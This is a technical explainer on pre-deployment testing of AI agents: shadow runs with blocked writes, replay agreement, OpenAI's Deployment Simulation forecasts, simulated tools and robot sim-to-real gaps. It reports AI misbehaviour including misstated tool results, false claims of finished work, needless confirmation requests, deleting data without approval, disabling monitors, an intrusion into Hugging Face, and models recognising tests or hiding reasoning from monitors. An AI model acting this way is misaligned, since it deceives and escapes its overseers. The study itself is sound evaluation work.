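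A run can pass all three checks and still behave differently under different settings. In one case, both sets of settings reproduced the output, the database changes and the grade. But every login produced the same access token with the reset, while 20 logins without it produced 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to create a playlist with the first one. This worked without the reset, but with it the logout had cancelled the only token, so the app refused. A candidate that took over at that point would have received a different response depending on how the testers had rebuilt the run.

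### Mirroring live requests and blocking writes

In the fourth method, the candidate receives a copy of each customer's message as it arrives and reads from the shop's real systems, so their past state doesn't have to be rebuilt. Software between the candidate and its tools blocks every call that would change something. In the kettle case, the candidate looks up the customer, finds the store credit and refuses the refund. This is the right decision for the right reason, provided the candidate reads the account before the incumbent pays.

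Now suppose there was no store credit and the candidate tries to pay the $40. The software logs and blocks the call, but the candidate can't continue without a result. *agent_shadow_mode*, a small open-source library documented on docs.rs, returns a placeholder that the developer chooses, such as the status "shadowed". A post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, describes a similar tool and recommends a fake result that keeps the agent going, such as "ok".

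Either choice affects the rest of the run. The candidate may treat "shadowed" as an error and retry or call a human, and the word is also a strong hint that this is a test. After "ok", the candidate's input includes a false record that the customer has the money, and everything it does next depends on that record.

For instance, the candidate might check the order before replying. The real database shows no refund from the candidate, so it may issue the refund again, and the log would contain two refunds when it would have issued only one in service. If the incumbent has already issued the refund, the candidate finds one with a reference number it has never seen. If the candidate doesn't check the order, it may promise the customer a confirmation email that nobody will send.

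A shadow run that always returns "ok" also doesn't test how the agent handles real failures, such as an expired card or a payment system that takes too long to respond. Agents can do serious damage when these happen, for example by repeating a payment that went through despite the delay.

The log is still good evidence up to and including the first blocked write. If the agent's only write comes at the end of the task, little is lost. But an agent that changes the customer's address, cancels an order and then places a new one acts on fake results for most of the task. The shop could instead send the writes to a test copy of its systems, where later lookups would reflect the candidate's changes. The copy would have to behave like the real payment system. A later section discusses this problem with simulated tools.

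### What counts as the same behaviour

If the candidate refunds the same $40 after a different series of lookups, has it reproduced the recorded run? Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a paper from IBM, distinguishes five levels of comparison. Applied to the refund agent, they would reveal these differences:

| What the tester compares | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| The final decision | One run pays the refund and the other refuses |
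| Which tools the agent used | Only one run looks up the customer |
| The order of the calls | One run reads the policy before the order, the other after it |
| The arguments of each call | One run looks up order A and the other order B |
| The results of each call | Both runs look up order A, but its status has changed in between |

The levels matter because an agent doesn't reliably repeat its own behaviour. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 invented cases three times in July 2026. Half the cases were alerts about suspicious transactions, and the rest were errors in financial data. The agreement score is the share of the three runs that match the most common version.

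| Compared | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95% | 94% |
| Tool names, in order | 69% | 67% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 52% | 45% |

Agreement between runs in the last row is lower than it looks, because the lowest possible score is 33%. Each run counts as matching itself, even when all three differ. The percentages exclude a few cases with incomplete records.

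In all three runs of one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order and passed the problem to a human. In one run, however, it worded a search differently and got no results, while in the other two it found an entry on 50 earlier cases that had also gone to a human. The explanation it wrote for the human also differed in all three runs, but only in wording, which still counts as a difference under the strictest comparison.

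Decisions can also change while the tools stay the same. In the earlier paper, GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model, used an unchanging sequence of tools in three transaction cases but made different decisions. A tester who compares only the tool sequences would miss this.

The number of repeats also affects the results. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that chooses one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs do so only 43% of the time. Comparing two agents therefore requires the same number of runs for each.

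Before blaming the candidate for departing from the record, the shop should rerun the incumbent on the same cases. If the incumbent departs from its own record just as often, the candidate's departures are weak evidence against it. In Gonuguntla's control runs, which made this check, one model departed from its own record nearly every time and the other about half the time. Gonuguntla attributes much of this gap to the software and number formats used to run the models. The shop should rerun the incumbent at about the same time as the candidate, because a provider can change a hosted model from one month to the next. For this reason, *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, does not guarantee exact replay for hosted models.

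High agreement doesn't prove that a record is good, either. In a separate experiment, Khatchadourian took 48 runs with perfect agreement and deleted the first tool call from each record. Agreement stayed perfect, as it did in a second version of the experiment that deleted all the calls. Vispute and Kadam recommend capturing tool calls with separate software instead of relying on the agent's own account. In their example, an agent reports a search in Montreal when the call it sent was for Ashburn.

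### Shadow tests in software and the lack of published trials

Software companies used shadow tests long before AI agents. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, a guide for engineers, describes Diffy, a tool from Twitter that compares the responses of a service's current and new versions. Diffy's premise is that two versions are equivalent if they give similar responses to a large and varied enough set of requests.

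That premise suits a service that gives the same response to the same request. With agents, the outputs of two versions may differ only because of random variation, and the versions may give similar replies after taking different actions. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* addresses the first problem by recommending that testers compare meaning rather than exact wording. It covers three layers of tests before the shadow test, from single components to complete tasks. Its passage on shadow tests has no instructions for blocking the new version's tool calls, so a shop that followed it literally could hide the new version's reply from the customer but still let both versions pay the same refund.

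GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes a more careful way to handle writes. A workflow at first only produces reports. It can then move to "staged" mode, which shows the changes it would make, and then to "shadow evaluation", which makes real changes to a safe target outside production. It writes to the production system only after these stages. The terms are confusing, because GitHub's staged mode is closer than its shadow evaluation to what plants call shadow mode. The order makes sense for the refund agent. Staff could first review the payments it proposes, then let it make them in a test account, where a later lookup would find them.

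Other guidance covers narrower uses. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes tests that detect configuration errors and slow responses in the systems that run a model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that medical and research organisations run a language model alongside their existing workflow and record its outputs before anyone acts on them.

No one seems to have published a shadow trial in which an AI agent handled live requests with its writes blocked, later took over, and performed as expected from the log. The advice is therefore based on experience with ordinary software and on reasoning about the method.

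*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes the nearest published trial, which tested a monitor that checks a working agent system for plausible but made-up output. On its first day in shadow mode, the monitor raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that around ten sources repeat for good reason. The alarm would have come back every day, but the developers corrected the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without another alarm. This result is useful, but it is easier to get than one for an agent, because a silent monitor doesn't affect its own inputs. The quiet period also doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught a real fault.

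*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to agents that control physical machines. Its shadow stage found problems that sandbox tests had missed, including an average of 8 cases of unstable retries and 17 of drift from the agent's rules per random seed. The use of random seeds suggests that the trials were simulated and not run on a working installation. The retry problems depended on live timing, so a sandbox could plausibly miss them in a real system too.

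Many teams seem to rely on people instead. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents already in service and found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The agents were simpler than those in many benchmarks, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A recorded run is more useful for short tasks because a candidate agent is less likely to diverge from it. With 95% agreement at each step, the candidate has about a 60% chance of completing ten steps without diverging, but only about an 8% chance of completing 50.

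## Forecasting a model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

A shop that replays old refund cases through a new agent wants to know how often the agent will misbehave in service. OpenAI has tried to forecast this for ChatGPT with a method it calls Deployment Simulation, and has compared the forecasts with real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases.

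### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is serving users and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit that looks for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
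4. Have a grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, label each response for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For all nine, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

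The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement. If the grader misses half of all lies, it will probably miss about half in both, and the forecast can still look accurate. The study therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict its own measurements, which may differ from the true rates of harm.

The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and traffic from developers' own software.

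Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. It registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March.

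### Predicting the direction of a change

OpenAI's usual safety tests include difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with Deployment Simulation on nine kinds of harmful content across three changes of model, a total of 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

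Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the team scored that as wrong. Without those three cases, replaying real conversations was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times. But the three cases also show a weakness of difficult prompts. Extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a test that every model passes could not have predicted that increase.

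In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts were right 9 times, little better than guessing. Some of those changes were probably noise, such as the drop in the self-harm rate from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

Only 4 of the 13 large changes were among the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two right. When the team included the kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of large changes across all the releases.

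Developers can't know beforehand which changes will be large, so they also need to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. Based on the published rates, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. Ten of those 12 rates moved in the predicted direction, seven of them by a factor of at least 1.5. Such forecasts are reliable enough to justify an investigation before release, but not to settle what the rate will be.

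### Why assuming no change did as well

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

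The most common kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 was about 150 times as frequent as the rarest, so any method that roughly identifies the common kinds will achieve a high correlation. Correlations calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures are about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The team had preregistered a test of exactly this comparison. It predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same, and it scored each forecast by how improbable the forecast made the outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real responses, the score is

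−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The simulation had the lower (better) score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two times in three.

The first registered forecasts also failed this test (p = 0.64), as did the blind ones (p = 0.20). The final figure is worse than the blind one because the team corrected a copying error. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look less accurate than it was.

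A few kinds of misbehaviour decided the result (rates per 100,000 responses):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

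The simulation clearly succeeded on the first row, where it predicted that false claims about tools would triple. It lost the test because of the third row, fabricated facts. Common misbehaviour counts for more in the score, and without that row the simulation would have had the better average.

OpenAI's announcement leaves out the failed test and emphasises the large changes. The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Large changes matter most to a decision about release, but selecting them after the results are known favours the simulation, because the no-change assumption is then always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

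The simulation did better against the difficult prompts, coming closer to the real rate for 6 of the 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047 for the average score). Williams and colleagues converted scores on those prompts into rates using the relationship between scores and real rates in three earlier models. They don't count the result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

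### Where the errors came from

The worst error is in the last row of the table, for a behaviour OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do a sum and acts as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast also implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate rose.

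To find the causes of such errors, the team later ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / observed rate = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / observed rate)

The first factor is the effect of using an older model's conversations. In the second factor, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference must come from the test setup or chance.

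The test setup caused the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the setup must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the test responses with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. They don't identify what suppressed calculator hacking, but it needs a browser tool and could easily depend on how the test provides that tool.

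This result bears on independence of inputs, because GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and its users' reactions to them, while GPT-5.2's conversations contain a different model's replies and the reactions to those. Switching between the two sets changed the rates by at most a factor of 2.5. An old record therefore fits fairly well for a single chat response and two successive versions of the same product. Gonuguntla's coding agents diverged from their records much sooner, but they had to act for many steps in a row.

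Conversations also change while a model is in service. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks, so users may not account for all the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, though their own sample covered a longer period.

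The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has less evidence behind it. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, according to a retrospective run on simulated responses from that model. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knows of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period. It was common in GPT-5.1, so the result doesn't show how well the audit finds rare misbehaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at this scale, to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

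### Whether the model could recognise the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Replaying real conversations should reduce this problem, because the inputs were not written as a test. The team checked this with GPT-5.2 by having a separate instance read each complete conversation and judge whether it came from real use or a test. Other monitors searched the original model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

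| Measure | Real traffic | Deployment Simulation | Purpose-built alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

The purpose-built tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Tests of coding and mathematics were nearly as obvious, scoring 98.9% or more on the first measure. The real conversations that the judge mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

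The simulated rates are all slightly lower than the real ones. Models often start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and according to a reply on the forum page for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, such events explain the higher rate in real use. If that is right, the simulation may have included too few of them. This would matter for the forecasts too, because Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

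### Simulating tools for a coding agent

The ChatGPT study provides little information about agents that edit files and run commands. To study such agents, the team used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. The team removed the last turn of each trajectory and had GPT-5.5 redo it. A single turn may contain many tool calls.

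An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the very damage that the test is meant to forecast. Another copy of GPT-5.4 therefore stood in for the tools and wrote their results. It had four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** A repeated call could receive the recorded result, and a similar call an adapted one. The simulator could also reproduce lost connections and other failures from the original run.
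- **The codebase as it stood at the time.** The simulator could run commands in an isolated copy and return the real output.
- **A database of past calls and results.** These came from other conversations and showed what each tool's results normally look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator could look up what a request would probably have returned.

In the kettle case, the equivalent of the second aid would be a copy of the shop's database from the day of the complaint. The candidate's customer lookup would then return the real account, including the store credit, even though the incumbent never looked up that account.

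To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge the shared history and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% an ideal simulation would reach. Each aid helped on its own. The team also had agents improve the instructions over eight rounds, alternating between the simulator's and the judge's.

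A simulation can look real and still give a bad forecast of harm. Suppose that in one trajectory in a thousand, the simulator grants the agent access to a server when the real system would have refused. The judge's score would hardly change, but the agent would have no refusal to try to get around, so the forecast for that behaviour would be too low. Such small errors matter because severe misbehaviour is also rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives the rate as about one in 10,000.

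The score also depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge. OpenAI later switched to a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that judge picked the simulated ending 42% of the time for one model and 42.6% for another.

Comparing rates of misbehaviour is more informative. OpenAI found that when GPT-5.4 redid its own trajectories with simulated tools, the rates roughly matched those in its real work, just about within the margin of error. This tests the simulator but doesn't forecast how a new model will behave.

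### What happened to the GPT-5.5 forecasts

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most of the coding categories. Williams and colleagues publish no observed rates for GPT-5.5, so their agent experiment does not test this prediction. They show that the simulated trajectories look realistic and that the method works for a model already in use, but whether it can predict the next agent's behaviour remains open.

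The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, gives an earlier account of these forecasts. OpenAI describes nearly all the additional misbehaviour as minor, such as changing code when the user had only asked a question. Some of the histories came from employees' work with a pre-final version of GPT-5.5, so the histories probably fitted the candidate better than an older model's would have.

The card also has forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, which remain unchecked too. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates.

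### Later forecasts

For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, OpenAI compared two simulations rather than a simulation and real traffic. It ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of GPT-5.5 conversations and reported the relative change in each behaviour's rate. That figure is still correct if the test setup halves the rate for both models, but not if it suppresses a behaviour in only one of them.

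The setup had improved, at least for harmful content. When GPT-5.5 answered its own old conversations, the median difference from its real rates was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. Several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to noise. The main warning was a predicted 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. OpenAI tested each category at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories would show a significant change by chance alone.

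Of the forecasts for agents, the coding forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to being confirmed. The simulation predicted more severe actions than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. But it gives no figures for that monitoring and doesn't report whether the forecast came first. Some of the replayed histories also came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol that employees were already using.

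OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 severe actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but there are two other reasons to interpret it cautiously.

One is that a model may recognise the test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated trajectories, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The close match between real and simulated chats for GPT-5.2 therefore did not carry over to Astra's coding work. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but this would not exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

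OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% a better guide here, because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. But that score measures whether GPT-5.6 Sol can pick out the real trajectory from a pair. Astra saw only one trajectory, and the forecast depends on whether Astra suspected a test.

The other reason is that the monitor relies on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Some of the drop in flags could come from reasoning that is harder to read. The monitor may also miss new kinds of misbehaviour. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI removed each category of misbehaviour in turn from the monitor's instructions and estimated that fewer than half of the severe cases would still have been rated severe.

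### Repeating the method with public conversations

No outside group seems to have replicated the main study, which requires OpenAI's private data. But the team also tested a version that outsiders could run, using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users shared their chats in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. The team regenerated the last response in 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

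Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 63.9% of the time. Outsiders normally can't read a model's chain of thought, so the team also graded the misalignment categories without it. The average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

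*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although the conversations were two to three years old. But 95% of the forecasts fell only within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is too imprecise for most decisions about a single model.

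Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or finished work, than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average. The weakness is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

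Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by their responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test conversations, this ranking was almost identical to Petri's, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may reflect general quality, such as following instructions and admitting uncertainty, rather than a tendency towards serious harm. Their judge may also be biased towards OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

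### What a single response leaves out

In the chat study, the test ended after GPT-5.4 wrote one response, so the user never answered it. If the refund agent's first reply wrongly promised $40, the grader could catch that mistake, but the test wouldn't show what the agent would do when the customer wrote back to ask where the money was.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. The result is plausible because they measured rates per response, which count every response equally. Harm that builds up over a few very long conversations barely affects such a rate, though it could be serious for the people in those conversations.

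Encouraging emotional dependence is one harm that could build up in this way. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 32.1, about three times the forecast. The error analysis suggests that the conversations alone can't explain the whole gap, because their largest effect on any category was a factor of 2.5. OpenAI also tests this behaviour with simulated users who react to each reply, which can show how a long conversation develops. Those tests are difficult by design, so they don't estimate how often the problem occurs in real use.

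The sample also limits which situations the method can cover. A million replayed conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and conversations recorded before a tool existed contain no uses of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting difficult cybersecurity tests. The Codex simulations used histories from employees' ordinary coding tasks, which are unlikely to elicit that behaviour.

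## Simulated worlds that respond to the agent, and the sim-to-real gap

Once a candidate acts differently from the record, a reactive simulator can generate the responses to its actions. If the refund agent promises the money by Friday, a simulated customer can write back on Saturday to complain. CERN's simulated building and OpenAI's simulated coding tools both responded to the system under test.

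The drawback is that the simulated responses may be wrong. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a system's performance in a simulator and its performance in reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways it can mislead testers. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the candidate passes in simulation but would fail in service. A simulator can also create false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulation.

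### Ranking candidates, predicting success and finding failures

How accurate a simulator must be depends on its use. If it is used only to rank agents, errors that affect all candidates equally don't change the result. Suppose that in service, the shop's candidate agent A would handle 90% of refund cases correctly and agent B 80%. The simulated customers are unusually difficult, so A scores 70% in the simulator and B 60%. The simulator underestimates both by 20 points, but the shop still picks the better agent.

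The same simulator would mislead the shop if the shop wanted to know whether A meets a standard of 85%. A simulator can predict a success rate only if its average error is small, or if the shop knows the size of that error and corrects for it.

Testers can check each failure they find in a simulator, either on the real system or with an expert, so a simulator can be useful for finding failures even if it is badly wrong about how often they occur. But it must include the conditions that cause them. If the simulated payment system never times out, the shop won't discover that its agent pays twice after a timeout. Like a shadow run, a simulator is therefore better at revealing a dangerous flaw than at showing that there is none.

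### How robot teams measure the gap

Robotics has some of the most direct measurements of the gap, because a team can run the same control policy in the simulator and on the robot, with the same object in the same place. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends paired measurements like these over judging a simulator by how realistic it looks. The paper compares the paired results using three measures. Spearman correlation shows how well the simulator's ranking of the policies matches the real ranking, Pearson correlation shows how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line, and mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) shows how serious the ranking mistakes are.

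To calculate MMRV, the team compares each policy with those the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and records the largest difference in real success rate. It then averages these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 40% of real trials. If the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the bottom two, the MMRV is about 0.23, a larger penalty for a mistake that could lead the team to choose a much worse policy.

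Several recent simulators rank policies very well. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the real robot with a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show. Its scores for eight policies had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs real scenes in a simulator and reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, with an MMRV of zero. Some of the policies *DREAM* tested differed in how much training data they had received, which probably made them easier to rank than two finished candidates of similar quality.

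Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated and still differ. In *DREAM*, all but one of the simulated rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. *WorldComposer* (2026) has a lower correlation, 0.91, but its simulated and real rates were close to equal, so it would be the better guide to how often a robot will succeed.

The mismatch can be much larger. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated scene from a single video and reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success rates over seven tasks. On one task, three policies succeeded in 48%, 60% and 32% of real trials but only 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation between the two sets is about 0.91, even though the simulator underestimated each policy's success rate by at least 32 percentage points.

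In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, policies scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality. A team therefore can't assume that its simulator underestimates real performance, or apply a correction worked out for a different simulator.

How well a simulator predicts real performance also depends on which policies are tested. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that simulation was still a poor guide to the real performance of leading general-purpose robot policies. Part of its remedy is to train the policies on some simulated data before testing them. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran unmodified policies in PolaRiS, the average correlation with real performance was more than 0.59 lower than in their own simulator. Each team had an interest in its own system doing well, but the difference also points to a practical problem with requiring extra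 training, because developers are then no longer testing the policy they planned to use.

Training in a simulator can also widen the gap. Ranawaka and colleagues tested a general-purpose policy on 13 tasks before and after training it on simulated examples of them:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 30% | 28% |
| After this training | 61% | 46% |

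The training clearly helped the real robot, but the gap grew from 2 points to 15. Part of the improvement apparently depended on features of the simulator. The same could happen to the refund agent if its developers kept rewriting its instructions until it did well with simulated customers.

### A robot simulator made from a video model

A conventional robot simulator needs a three-dimensional model of every object, including physical properties such as weight and friction. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a video generator instead. The team trained Veo 2, which makes videos from text, further on recordings of robots. The resulting model receives the current images from the robot's four cameras and a series of planned arm positions, and generates the images that should follow. The policy chooses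 its next movements based on those images, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. A person then judges whether the robot completed the task.

The team tested all three uses of a simulator and checked the results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The video model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy in familiar scenes, but its predicted success rates were too low.

The team then used an image editor to add things the policies had not seen in training, and built matching scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would cause the most trouble, followed by a coloured cloth in the background and then soft toys lying nearby. The predicted rates were again too low, but the videos helped explain the failures. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for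 a banana, which was more familiar.

To look for dangerous behaviour, the team generated scenes with a hazard. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was close to the block. The simulated robot touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors from it. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. These cases show that the method can find real hazards without putting anyone at risk. They don't show how many hazards it misses or how many of its warnings are false.

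The video model also makes mistakes that a physics simulator would not. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The model has particular difficulty generating contact with small objects, and the team has not yet produced consistent videos of a minute or longer.

### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

If a simulator is wrong by a predictable amount, testers can measure the error and remove it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a method called SureSim that does this. The team runs many trials in simulation and a smaller number both in simulation and on the robot. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

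estimated success = average of the simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. The team also runs 50 other trials both in simulation and in reality, and the robot succeeds in 36 of the simulated trials (72%) and 40 of the real ones (80%). The simulated success rate is 8 points too low in these pairs, so the team adds 8 points to the original 70% and gets a corrected estimate of 78%. This correction works only if the 50 pairs are a random sample of the cases the team cares about. If the team chose the 50 easiest cases, the correction could be wrong for the others.

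The team could have ignored the simulator and used the 80% from the real trials. With 50 trials, that figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Whether the simulator improves on this depends on how often the two results agree in individual trials:

| Result of the 50 paired trials | Errors all in one direction | Errors in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 36 | 34 |
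| Only the real trial succeeds | 4 | 6 |
| Only the simulated trial succeeds | 0 | 2 |
| Both fail | 10 | 8 |
| Margin of error after correction | 8 points | 11 points |

Both columns have 40 real successes and 36 simulated ones, so the correction is the same. In the first column, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 95 real trials. In the second, the 1,000 simulated trials add no precision. These margins use a standard approximation, while SureSim uses a stricter calculation that stays valid for small samples.

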